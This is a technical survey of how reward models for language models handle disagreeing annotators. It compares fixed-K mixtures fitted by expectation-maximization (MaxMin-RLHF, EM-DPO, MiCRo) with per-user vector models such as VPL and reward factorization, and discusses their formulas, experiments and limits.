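# Fixed numbers of preference types versus nonparametric priors in reward modeling for language models

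## How human choices become a reward model, and how types of people enter it

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. To build one, developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit the model so that the chosen responses score higher. They then train a language model to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

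The annotators who give these labels often disagree. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), agreement between annotators is only 63–73% across three well-known datasets: Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, OpenAI's summarization data, and the data behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A standard reward model gives each response one score, so it cannot represent two people wanting different things. One remedy is to assume that annotators fall into hidden groups, or types, each with its own reward function. Researchers usually choose the number of types, K, before fitting the model. The Dirichlet process, a long-established statistical tool, does not require fixing the number in advance, but it is rare in reward modeling.

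### From choices to scores

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual account of the pipeline. A developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on good demonstrations and samples from it two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$. A person picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, supposes that each response has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a choice depends on the gap between the two scores:

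$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give an even chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the network parameters that make the observed choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser of each comparison, the developer minimizes the negative log-likelihood:

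$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a given prompt changes no probability. The scores are therefore not identifiable, meaning that different parameter values give the same distribution of data. Developers often handle this by shifting the rewards so that they average zero. The lack of identifiability also means that a 3 from one reward function cannot be compared directly with a 2 from another.

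Sometimes annotators rank several responses instead of choosing between two. The Plackett-Luce model treats such a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best of all $m$ responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on.

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_m \mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m-1}\frac{e^{r(x,y_j)}}{\sum_{l=j}^{m} e^{r(x,y_l)}}$$

With $m=2$ this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

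Next comes the language model itself, which in this setting researchers call the policy, $\pi$: a distribution over responses to each prompt. The developer trains it to earn a high score without moving far from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is a penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the starting one, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without it the policy could drift to responses unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores mean little, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The problem has an exact solution:

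$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula round. Solved for the reward, it reads $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and since Bradley-Terry uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. One can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, with its own log-probability ratio in the role of the reward. This is direct preference optimization (DPO). It does away with the separate reward model, though not with the assumption behind it: there is still one implicit reward for everybody.

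### One reward for a divided population

Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and the other 20% prefer B. A single Bradley-Terry reward can fit this exactly with $\sigma(r_A-r_B)=0.8$, which gives a reward gap of $\log 4$, about 1.39.

The same gap can describe two different populations. In one, four people in five firmly want A and the fifth firmly wants B. In the other, everyone is identical and undecided, and picks A 80% of the time. In either case, two annotators chosen at random agree with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, which is in the middle of the 63–73% range. *Diffusion Reward Models* attributes most of the disagreement in those datasets to genuine individual preferences. That may be right, but an agreement rate cannot distinguish such preferences from shared indecision.

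The policy step can then magnify the majority. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the exact solution makes the odds of A over B equal to $4^{1/\beta}$. The trained model answers A 80% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 94% of the time with $\beta=0.5$. With $\beta=0.1$, it answers B about once in a million times. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, uses the same proportions to illustrate one possible aim, a model that mirrors the population and so should answer "No" 80% of the time when 80% of people oppose a proposal. Training on a single reward produces such a model only if $\beta$ happens to have the right value.

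Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, worked out the general case. They write the population's preference as a weighted sum of the groups' preferences, with each group weighted by its share of the feedback, and show that the loss is lowest when the single reward model reproduces this average. They also give a lower bound on the distance between the fitted reward and a given group's own reward. This bound rises as the group's tastes become more distinctive and as its share shrinks. In their experiment on film reviews, the majority wanted positive sentiment and the minority wanted brevity. The language model they trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored the request for brevity, although short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups because the majority hardly cared about length.

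Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that if choices come from a mixture of types, and every type has at least some minimum share on every prompt, then any single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no richer network can remove. This error grows with the spread between the types. The result does not imply that a mixture always predicts better. On the lone pair A and B, a mixture that does not know who is choosing predicts 80%, just as the single reward does.

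The difference shows up when we add a compromise response, C. Suppose 80% of people rank the responses A, C, B and 20% rank them B, C, A. A then beats C, C beats B, and A beats B, each with 80% of the vote. Bradley-Terry cannot produce these three results together. Two gaps of $\log 4$ add up to $\log 16$, so the model that fits the first two pairs predicts that A beats B 94% of the time. A mixture of two types can produce all three results.

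### Two ways to write the mixture

There are two common ways to put types into the likelihood, and they differ in what a type belongs to. In the per-annotator mixture each person has one type and keeps it. Let $w_k$ be the share of type $k$ and $r_k$ its reward function, and let annotator $i$ of $N$ give $n_i$ labels:

$$L_{\text{annotator}}=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \prod_{j=1}^{n_i}\sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij},y^{w}_{ij})-r_k(x_{ij},y^{l}_{ij})\big)$$

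In the per-comparison mixture every label draws a type afresh:

$$L_{\text{comparison}}=\prod_{n}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x_n)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x_n,y^{w}_{n})-r_k(x_n,y^{l}_{n})\big)$$

In the per-annotator version, the product over a person's labels is inside the sum, so the dataset must include an annotator identifier, a code that links labels from the same person. The per-comparison version doesn't need this identifier.

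The difference between the per-annotator and per-comparison mixtures is easiest to see when each person gives two labels. If everyone in the 80/20 population with firm tastes answers two questions that divide the types in the same way, the per-annotator mixture with the right two types predicts that 80% of people side with the majority twice, 20% side with the minority twice, and hardly anyone switches. The per-comparison mixture with the same types predicts 64% twice with the majority, 4% twice with the minority, and 32% who switch, because it treats the two answers as if they came from two unrelated people. A population of identical, undecided people would produce those numbers too. On a question like this, identifiers make it possible to distinguish firm types from indecision. Without them, a fitting method has to rely on subtler signs, such as the misfit over response C.

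Both versions are in use. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) takes the per-annotator approach, grouping N workers, each with their own dataset, into K clusters. It presents clustering as a compromise between one reward model per user, which would be impractical, and a single model for everyone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also starts from a population of human types, each with its own Bradley-Terry reward, but it aims to infer a new person's reward from a few of that person's choices.

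Shen and colleagues use the per-comparison version, with weights that depend on the prompt, and treat K as a hyperparameter, a setting the researcher chooses. They call the components subpopulations. But they built two of their training sets from responses rated on several quality dimensions, making a separate comparison for each dimension and pooling these comparisons (23,500 from one dataset and 5,800 from the other). The comparisons in such data differ in the criterion used, which need not correspond to any group of people. A component that the mixture recovers from them may well be a criterion that everyone shares.

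### Fixing K, leaving it open, or doing without types

Nobody records which type a label came from, so a mixture is awkward to fit. Expectation-maximization (EM) handles this by alternating between two steps. It estimates the probability, under the current reward functions, that each annotator or comparison belongs to each type, then refits every type's reward function with those probabilities as weights. The number of types, K, must be chosen before fitting. Chakraborty and colleagues use EM to obtain one reward function per group, then train the policy for whichever group does worst.

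A Dirichlet process is a prior over mixtures with no fixed number of types. A new annotator either joins an existing type, with a probability that grows with the type's size, or starts a new one. The concentration parameter controls how likely a new type is. More data can reveal more types, and fitting the model gives a range of plausible values for K, the number of types.

A reward model can also drop types and instead take as input a learned vector for each user, called a user embedding. Variational preference learning (VPL) is a well-known example. According to *P-GenRM* (2026), it infers a hidden variable for the user from a few of that user's choices, without identity or demographic data. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) includes a toy problem in which the choices come from four simulated kinds of annotator, each with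 a bell-shaped reward function. Standard RLHF averages the four, while VPL recovers them separately. A vector model can therefore find existing groups, at least in a case this simple, which weakens the argument for assuming types from the outset.

So the choice is whether to fix K, leave it open, or do without types altogether.

### What current work does

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed work up to October 2026 on models that represent human disagreement instead of averaging it away. They coded 70 works. Sorted by whose preferences the work represents, or by the reason it fell outside their main scheme, the counts are:

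| Basis of the classification | Works |
|---|---|
| A measured population, country or demographic group | 29 |
| A perspective or objective, with no human reference group specified | 16 |
| Individual users | 6 |
| Latent or method-defined preference structure | 5 |
| Communities, roles or personas | 5 |
| Another normative aim, such as social choice or fairness | 5 |
| Social data, with no pluralistic objective specified | 4 |

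Hidden types belong in the row with five entries, which differ in kind. Distributional preference learning captures uncertainty about the reward without separating the groups that cause it, and PluralLLM is a federated learning method. The count is also low, because Wu and Bodhwani cite both MaxMin-RLHF and VPL but include neither among the 70. They describe their corpus as the product of one search protocol and a single coding, and don't claim that it covers the whole field.

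Shetty and colleagues sort methods by what the finished model should do, so the work relevant here falls into different categories. They place MaxMin-RLHF with methods that try to cover the range of reasonable answers; PAL, which learns from heterogeneous preferences, with methods that match a population's distribution; and LoRe, a low-rank reward model, with methods that steer towards a given perspective. Readers of this scheme would have little reason to ask how each method's number of types was chosen.

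*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) groups recent reward models by their hidden structure into low-rank models, reward factorization, latent-variable personalization, ideal-point or mixture models, and shared reward features. Most of these describe a user by continuous quantities, so the modeler chooses a number of dimensions rather than a number of types. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the standard preference model assumes one preference mechanism for all annotators. It links disagreement to hierarchical models and to paired-comparison models with random effects, in which each person deviates from a common pattern by a random amount.

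None of the 70 titles in Wu and Bodhwani's corpus mentions a Dirichlet process or any other nonparametric prior, and none contains the word "mixture". However, titles are weak evidence of a paper's methods.

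## The case for a fixed number of types fitted by expectation-maximization

Researchers who fix the number of types rarely claim that people fall into exactly two or four groups. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, concede that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum. They defend discrete types as an approximation that researchers in psychometrics, economics and recommender systems already use, and that makes a model easier to interpret and to learn from limited data.

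Everyone in a type shares one reward function, so a person who gave ten labels benefits from the thousands that similar people gave. A developer can also examine a handful of reward functions one at a time, which nobody could do with a separate function for each user. Shen and colleagues suggest running each component of a mixture on safety benchmarks and switching off any that gives unusually high scores to responses labeled as bad. People could also read the responses that each component scores highest.

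The method is also easy to adopt, because a team that can already train one reward model needs to add little more than a weight on each training example to train several.

### How far a single reward is from each group

Chakraborty and colleagues prove their lower bound on the distance between a single reward and a group's own for linear rewards, $r(x,y)=\langle\phi,\psi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\psi$ is a vector of features with length at most $D$ and $\phi$ holds the weights. Group $u$ has its own weights $\phi_u$ and supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the feedback, while $\phi^*$ is the single set of weights that reproduces the population's average preferences. The bound, their Lemma 1, is:

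$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D},\qquad \epsilon=\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_j)-\max_{k\neq u}\mathrm{TV}(p_k,p_j)$$

TV is the total variation distance, which for a single comparison is the absolute difference between two groups' probabilities of choosing the first response. Group $j$ is the reference point.

The proof has two steps. First, the logistic function has a limited slope, so if two sets of weights give different choice probabilities, the weights must differ by some minimum amount. Second, by the triangle inequality, group $u$'s distance from the average is at least its distance from $j$ minus the distance from $j$ to the average. The average is a weighted sum of the groups, so the distance from $j$ to the average can't exceed the weighted sum of the groups' distances from $j$. Collecting terms gives the factor $1-\eta_u$.

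With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them. In the population where 80% firmly want A and 20% firmly want B, that distance is about 1. The average is 0.8 away from the minority and 0.2 away from the majority, and the minority's bound is four times as large as the majority's.

With more groups, the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is positive, which requires group $u$ to be further from $j$ than every other group is. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that one such outlying group exists and call it the minority, so they define it by distance rather than by size. A small group with middling tastes may therefore get no guarantee. The lemma also assumes that some single reward reproduces the average exactly, and the example with the compromise response C shows that this can be impossible. Shen and colleagues' theorem on the error of a single model covers that case. The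 lemma's bound can also be made eight times larger, because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4.

The experiments show how this works out in accuracy. GPT-4 played the annotators. In one group it preferred responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and in the other it preferred responses that only a PhD student in the field could follow. Chakraborty and colleagues trained one reward model on the mixed labels and varied the ratio of the groups:

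| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority | Accuracy on minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Between the first row and the last, accuracy fell 28 percentage points for the minority and rose 5 for the majority. Most of the minority's loss occurred by 2:1, where the model's accuracy for that group was slightly below chance. So a single reward can fail a minority that isn't tiny.

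### Assigning each annotator to one type

To recover the groups, Chakraborty and colleagues begin with K pretrained reward models. For each annotator, they multiply together the probabilities that each model gives to that person's labels, and assign the annotator entirely to the model with the highest product. They then refit each model with the ordinary reward-modeling loss, using only the labels of the annotators assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the procedure converges. This is a "hard" form of EM, similar to K-means clustering but with reward models in place of cluster centers.

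Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm on three pairs of user groups with opposed preferences: easy or expert-level answers, concise or very informative answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing, so a mixed training set had 60 users. The base model was Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and the algorithm trained two reward models. After the fourth iteration, every user was in the right cluster, and they report similarly good results on all three pairs.

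This shows that the procedure works when the types exist. But the test was easy, because everyone in a group followed the same instruction, the two instructions contradicted each other, the algorithm received the correct K, and the training users were split evenly between the two groups. The case for types in the table above relies on minorities of one in seven or one in eleven, and the clustering result does not cover minorities that small.

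### Dividing an annotator between types

Chidambaram and colleagues (AISTATS 2026) combine the standard, soft form of EM with DPO in a method they call EM-DPO. Each type gets its own copy of the starting language model, and the copy's log-probability ratio serves as that type's reward.

In the E-step, the algorithm computes each annotator's responsibilities. Write $p_k(i,j)$ for the probability that type $k$'s current model gives to the $j$-th choice of annotator $i$, and $w_k$ for the current share of type $k$. Then

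$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{w_k\prod_{j}p_k(i,j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}w_l\prod_{j}p_l(i,j)}$$

Suppose type 1 has a share of 0.7 and type 2 a share of 0.3, and an annotator has given three labels. The labels have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 under type 1, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 under type 2.

$$\text{Type 1: } 0.7\times0.8\times0.7\times0.4=0.1568\qquad \text{Type 2: } 0.3\times0.3\times0.4\times0.6=0.0216$$

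The responsibility of type 1 is $0.1568/(0.1568+0.0216)\approx0.88$, and type 2 gets the remaining 0.12.

In the M-step, the new share of each type is the average of its responsibilities over all annotators. Each type's policy then trains on everybody's labels, weighted by responsibility:

$$\phi_k\leftarrow\arg\max_{\phi}\;\sum_i\gamma_{ik}\sum_j\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y^w_{ij}\mid x_{ij})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w_{ij}\mid x_{ij})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y^l_{ij}\mid x_{ij})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l_{ij}\mid x_{ij})}\right)$$

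Apart from the weight $\gamma_{ik}$, this is the ordinary DPO objective. Each of our annotator's three labels has weight 0.88 when training type 1 and 0.12 when training type 2. If the types share no parameters, the M-step splits into K separate training runs. The same scheme handles a choice among three or more responses if a softmax over all of them replaces the logistic function.

Soft assignment matters mainly for annotators who label little. In the example, both methods favor type 1. But if the annotator had given only the third label, Chakraborty and colleagues' rule would compare 0.4 with 0.6 and assign the person to type 2, because the rule ignores how common each type is. The soft E-step would compare $0.7\times0.4=0.28$ with $0.3\times0.6=0.18$ and give type 1 a responsibility of 0.61. With many labels, the difference disappears. If evidence accumulated at the example's average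 rate over 32 labels, the odds in favor of type 1 would be about 400,000 to one, and soft and hard assignment would be practically the same.

Chidambaram and colleagues also assume that prompts are independent of type, so the E-step formula has no term for which prompts a person saw. This is reasonable when a company assigns prompts at random. It is less reasonable when users write their own, because a person's questions may reveal a good deal about what they want, and this E-step would ignore that evidence.

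### Recovering four countries

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of poll results by country on topics such as politics, religion and economics. They simulated users from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%), each of whom answered 32 different questions. For each question, they drew the preferred answer from the distribution of answers in the user's country and picked the rejected answer at random from the other options. For example, a simulated Mexican user had an 84% chance of choosing "support" when asked about using the army against drug traffickers. They used GPT-4 to rephrase every question ten times and trained on eight of the eleven versions. The dataset had 1,500 training users, with 48,000 comparisons in total, and 400 test users.

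The base model was Mistral 7B, another open model. For each country, Chidambaram and colleagues looked for the policy in the trained set with the highest average reward margin, meaning the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected answer. The table gives accuracy first and the margin second:

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everybody | 0.681 / 0.613 | 0.732 / 1.139 | 0.754 / 1.187 | 0.754 / 1.187 |
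| K-means on text embeddings, then DPO | 0.702 / 0.750 | 0.718 / 1.228 | 0.747 / 1.307 | 0.765 / 1.163 |
| EM-DPO | 0.710 / 0.853 | 0.715 / 1.474 | 0.747 / 1.558 | 0.767 / 1.617 |
| DPO with the true country labels | 0.703 / 0.733 | 0.740 / 1.302 | 0.738 / 1.233 | 0.779 / 1.183 |

EM-DPO has the largest margin in every case, larger even than training on the true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues take this as a sign that it can find structure inside the labeled groups. But a margin also grows when a model becomes more confident without ranking any pair differently, and the accuracies suggest that something like this happened. Averaged over the four countries, accuracy is 73.0% for the single model, 73.5% for EM-DPO and 74.0% with the true labels.

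So even knowing every user's country adds only one percentage point, which leaves a clustering method very little to gain. The results by country are also mixed. Britain, the smallest group, gained almost 3 points from EM-DPO, consistent with the argument about minorities, but Indonesia, the next smallest, lost nearly 2.

The K-means baseline was also at a disadvantage because it had two clusters while EM-DPO had four. A method allowed to use its best policy for each country does better with more policies to choose from.

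The way the users were simulated also limits the result. A simulated Mexican answers each question with a fresh draw from Mexico's poll, so only nationality connects that person's answers. Real Mexicans disagree with one another consistently across questions. The simulated population has exactly four types because the design left out this consistent variation within each country, which might have blurred them.

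### Weights that depend on the prompt

EM-DPO requires another whole language model for each additional type. Shen and colleagues' MiCRo avoids this by freezing a reward model with 3 billion parameters and training K small linear "heads" on top of it, each of which turns the model's internal features into a score. A small network, the router, takes the prompt as input and produces the weights of the K heads. Adding a type means adding one linear layer and one more output to the router.

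They also drop the alternation between steps and minimize the negative log-likelihood of the mixture by gradient descent. This is closer to EM than it looks. If $p_k$ is the probability of a label under head $k$, then

$$\nabla\log\sum_k w_k\,p_k=\sum_k\gamma_k\,\nabla\log(w_k\,p_k)$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the responsibility of head $k$ for that label. Each head receives its ordinary gradient multiplied by its responsibility, so the E-step takes place inside every gradient update.

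Shen and colleagues train on HelpSteer2 and RPR, two sets of responses rated on five and nine criteria, such as helpfulness or humor. They look for the head that best predicts each criterion. The best heads averaged 92.1% accuracy on RPR, a relative improvement of 5.5% over a mixture with fixed weights, and 81.1% on HelpSteer2, a relative improvement of 1.1%. Shen and colleagues use the fixed-weight mixture to represent Chakraborty and colleagues' approach.

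Picking the best head for each criterion requires knowing the criterion. In a second stage, Shen and colleagues therefore retrain the router on 50 examples per criterion, with the user's wishes written into the prompt. The average accuracies were:

| Training data, test data | Single reward | Fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, HelpSteer2 | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.783 |
| RPR, RPR | 0.659 | 0.784 | 0.822 |
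| HelpSteer2, RPR | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.813 |
| A pool of 700,000 comparisons, RPR | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.811 |

MiCRo comes first in every row, but its router had examples that stated the criterion, and the other two methods did not. The fixed-weight column gives a more informative comparison, in which the plain mixture beats a single reward clearly in one row and narrowly in another, and loses narrowly in the other two, including the row with by far the most data. A mixture of types is of limited use to a developer who can't tell which type is present. Shen and colleagues get that information from the prompt and the stated criterion, and Chakraborty and colleagues get it from the annotator's other labels.

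### Clustering real annotators

The groups so far came from simulations or rating criteria. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* is a rare attempt to group real people. It uses the Reddit TL;DR data, in which workers with IDs chose between summaries of posts. Forty workers appear in both the training and test splits, and the main experiment used 21 of them. GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small language model, learned the reward together with a vector for each worker. The study then used these vectors to split the workers into two groups and gave each group its own reward model.

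The single model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the two group models 53.2% and 52.7%, all barely better than chance. These figures are also not directly comparable, because the single model's covers all 21 workers while each group model's covers only its own group. The study does not report the single model's accuracy on each group.

The two groups may also not be real. With vectors of length 8, the study highlights pairs of workers with similarities of up to 0.80, on a scale from −1 to 1. But 21 workers form 210 pairs, and if their vectors were random, we would expect about one pair to be at least that similar. With vectors of length 16, the study highlights different pairs, with similarities of only 0.45 and 0.41. If the groups reflected stable differences in taste, the same workers should resemble each other at both lengths. The study describes itself as preliminary,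 and its result neither supports nor refutes the case for types.

Outside language models, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses a variant of expectation-maximization called leaky EM to divide users into clusters and learn a reward model for each, then trains one robot policy per cluster. Its experiments compare this with a policy per user and with a single policy for everyone when labels are sparse and noisy. This is a sensible test of types, since pooling labels across users matters most when each user has given few.

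### Starting values

EM improves on its initial values, so its result depends on them. If all K policies start as copies of the same language model with equal shares, each type has responsibility $1/K$ for every annotator. All the copies then receive the same training and remain identical unless something breaks the symmetry. Hard assignment can also fail if one initial reward model happens to fit every annotator best. That model receives all the annotators, and the others have no data to learn from.

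EM may reach a poor answer even from a reasonable starting point. Exact EM never lowers the likelihood between iterations, but it can stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps although a quite different grouping would fit better. With neural networks, the guarantee that the likelihood never falls is only approximate, because the M-step runs a limited amount of gradient descent instead of solving the problem exactly.

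Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that EM is sensitive to initialization and may converge to saddle points, flat points that aren't optima, so they start from a K-means clustering of the annotators. They suggest that demographic data or a language model acting as judge could provide better initial guesses, and they leave the stability of EM with large language models to future research.

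A K-means start breaks the symmetry, but it also pulls the result towards whatever the text embeddings capture, such as topic or length. Statisticians usually run EM from many random starts and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. Doing that here would take noticeably more compute, but not a prohibitive amount. A DPO run took Chidambaram and colleagues about 15 minutes on eight H100 processors, and they used five EM iterations. If each run trains one policy, a fit with four types takes about five hours, and ten starts would take about fifty.

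### Choosing K

The most obvious objection to a fixed K is that somebody has to choose it. Chidambaram and colleagues reply that K need not be known in advance, since a developer can tune it like any other setting: fit the model with several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data. The studies chose K as follows:

| Study | K | How the value was chosen | True number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
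| Chakraborty and colleagues | 2 | Given to the algorithm | 2, by design |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, GlobalOpinionQA | 4 | Reward margins on validation data | 4, by design |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, personality data | 4 | Reward margins on validation data | 3, by design |
| Shen and colleagues | Set by hand | Accuracy was fairly stable as K grew | Unknown; the data mix rating criteria |
| *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* | 2 | No rule given | Unknown |

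Only Chidambaram and colleagues describe a procedure for choosing the number of types, K, that could have given a wrong answer, and on one of their two datasets it did. The personality data come from three artificial personalities, each with fixed weights on traits such as openness and extraversion, but validation picked four types. On both datasets, accuracy showed no trend as K changed. The choice rested on the margins, which either peaked at four or rose only slightly beyond it. Since margins also reflect confidence, a plateau in them doesn't reliably indicate the number of groups.

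The validation data are also a problem. Chidambaram and colleagues envision extensive preference data from a small but diverse set of users, and their experiments used validation data generated from each of the true groups. They argue that it matters little which groups the validation data come from, because K = 4 looked best whichever group supplied them. But in a real project the developer wouldn't know which groups exist, and a group missing from the validation users couldn't influence the choice of K.

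Defenders of a fixed K can answer that a precise count is unnecessary. Shen and colleagues found that too few components can limit the model, while extra ones make little difference, so a developer could simply choose a large K. This is a good answer if the aim is to predict choices. It is weaker if the developer wants to interpret the types as groups of people, because a large K may split one group in two. It is weaker still if a later step trains the policy for the worst-off type, because every type can then affect the result.

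One also cannot find the number of types by fitting a large K and counting the types that remain in use, at least with MiCRo. Its loss includes a penalty that pushes the router's weights towards equality on every prompt so that no single head dominates, but this also keeps unneeded heads in use.

EM-DPO's memory use grows in proportion to K, the number of groups, and its computing time grows at least as fast, because more groups may take more iterations to converge. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider their resources as well as the validation results when they choose K.

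## The case for giving each user a vector instead of a type

Each new trait multiplies the number of possible types, because tastes can combine. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, simulated users who each felt strongly about two of seven traits, such as answer length, and could lean either way on both. This gives 84 possible combinations of preferences. A finite mixture would need 84 types to represent them exactly, while a vector of seven numbers can represent any one of them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, let each simulated user like or dislike each of 13 features, which allows $2^{13}$, or 8,192, possible users.

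People also differ in how strongly they hold the same preference. Two users may both prefer short answers, but one would give up a lot of detail for brevity and the other very little. If they share a type, they get the same reward function, whereas vectors can give one a weight of 1.2 on brevity and the other 0.3. Real tastes may not vary smoothly, but a vector model doesn't have to assume they do, because vectors can also cluster.

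Vector models also pool labels across users, which was the main argument for types. Everyone's labels train the same network, and only a short vector is specific to each user. For a new user, the developer keeps the network fixed and estimates the vector from a few labels, between 5 and 50 in most of the experiments below.

### An encoder that turns labels into a vector

Variational preference learning (VPL) conditions the reward on a hidden vector $z$ that stands for the user, so the reward becomes $r(x,y,z)$. Training repeats four steps:

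1. Pick a user $i$ and a set $C_i$ of that user's labeled pairs.
2. Feed $C_i$ to a network called the encoder, which outputs the mean and variance of a bell-shaped distribution over $z$, written $q(z\mid C_i)$.
3. Draw a $z$ from this distribution and use it to score two responses that the same user compared.
4. Adjust the encoder and the reward network so that the response the user chose scores higher.

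Ideally, the developer would maximize the probability of each choice averaged over all possible values of $z$, but that average is intractable. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* therefore maximizes a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\log P(y^w\succ y^l\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C_i)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^w,z)-r(x,y^l,z)\big)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid C_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

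The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalizes moving the user's distribution away from a fixed prior $p(z)$, so separating two users improves the objective only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

VPL uses the Bradley-Terry model, which leaves the scale of rewards loosely determined. Different values of $z$ can therefore give rewards of very different sizes, so a policy trained for many users receives uneven signals. The proposed remedy replaces a response's raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other responses. These probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which puts rewards for different users on a common scale.

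The language experiments with VPL used simulated users built from UltraFeedback, a public set of responses with scores on several criteria. One user always chose the more helpful response and another the more honest one. A larger version had four users, one per criterion. A second dataset, Pets, had two users who agreed on the best and worst of four animals but disagreed about the middle two. To estimate a user's vector, the encoder received between two and eight labels on UltraFeedback and up to four on Pets.

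| Test | Language model | Single reward | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | GPT-2 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Pets, disputed pairs only | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The gap is large with two users partly because the UltraFeedback tests left out pairs on which all the users agreed. Two users therefore disagree about every remaining pair, and no single reward can satisfy both. With four users, the gain falls from 25 points to 8. Each of these "users" is really a criterion, so the experiments, like VPL's toy problem, involve only a few discrete types and don't test the claim that vectors handle differences of degree.

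VPL does seem safe to use when information about the user is worthless. When half of a user's labels were flipped at random, which removes all information about the user, VPL's accuracy matched that of the single reward. With a quarter of them flipped, VPL still did better than the single reward. It did about as well as the single reward on data from a population with uniform preferences.

### Shared features and personal weights

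A simpler design does without the encoder. One network computes a list of features $f(x,y)$ for each response, and user $i$ has a vector of weights $v_i$ of the same length:

$$r_i(x,y)=v_i^\top f(x,y)$$

The features can be learned from data, so the developer doesn't have to name or list them. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, learn a mapping from a pretrained model's internal representation to a much shorter list of features, and fit it together with each user's weights on the pooled labels. They assume that users are diverse, meaning that their weight vectors together cover every dimension of the feature space. Without this assumption, the method could fail for new users. If nobody in the training data cares about friendliness, for instance, the network can't learn to measure it from the labels, and the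 method can't represent the preferences of a new user who does care about it. For cases where each person has given too few labels for an individual reward, Park and colleagues fall back on types, using a clustering method to group users.

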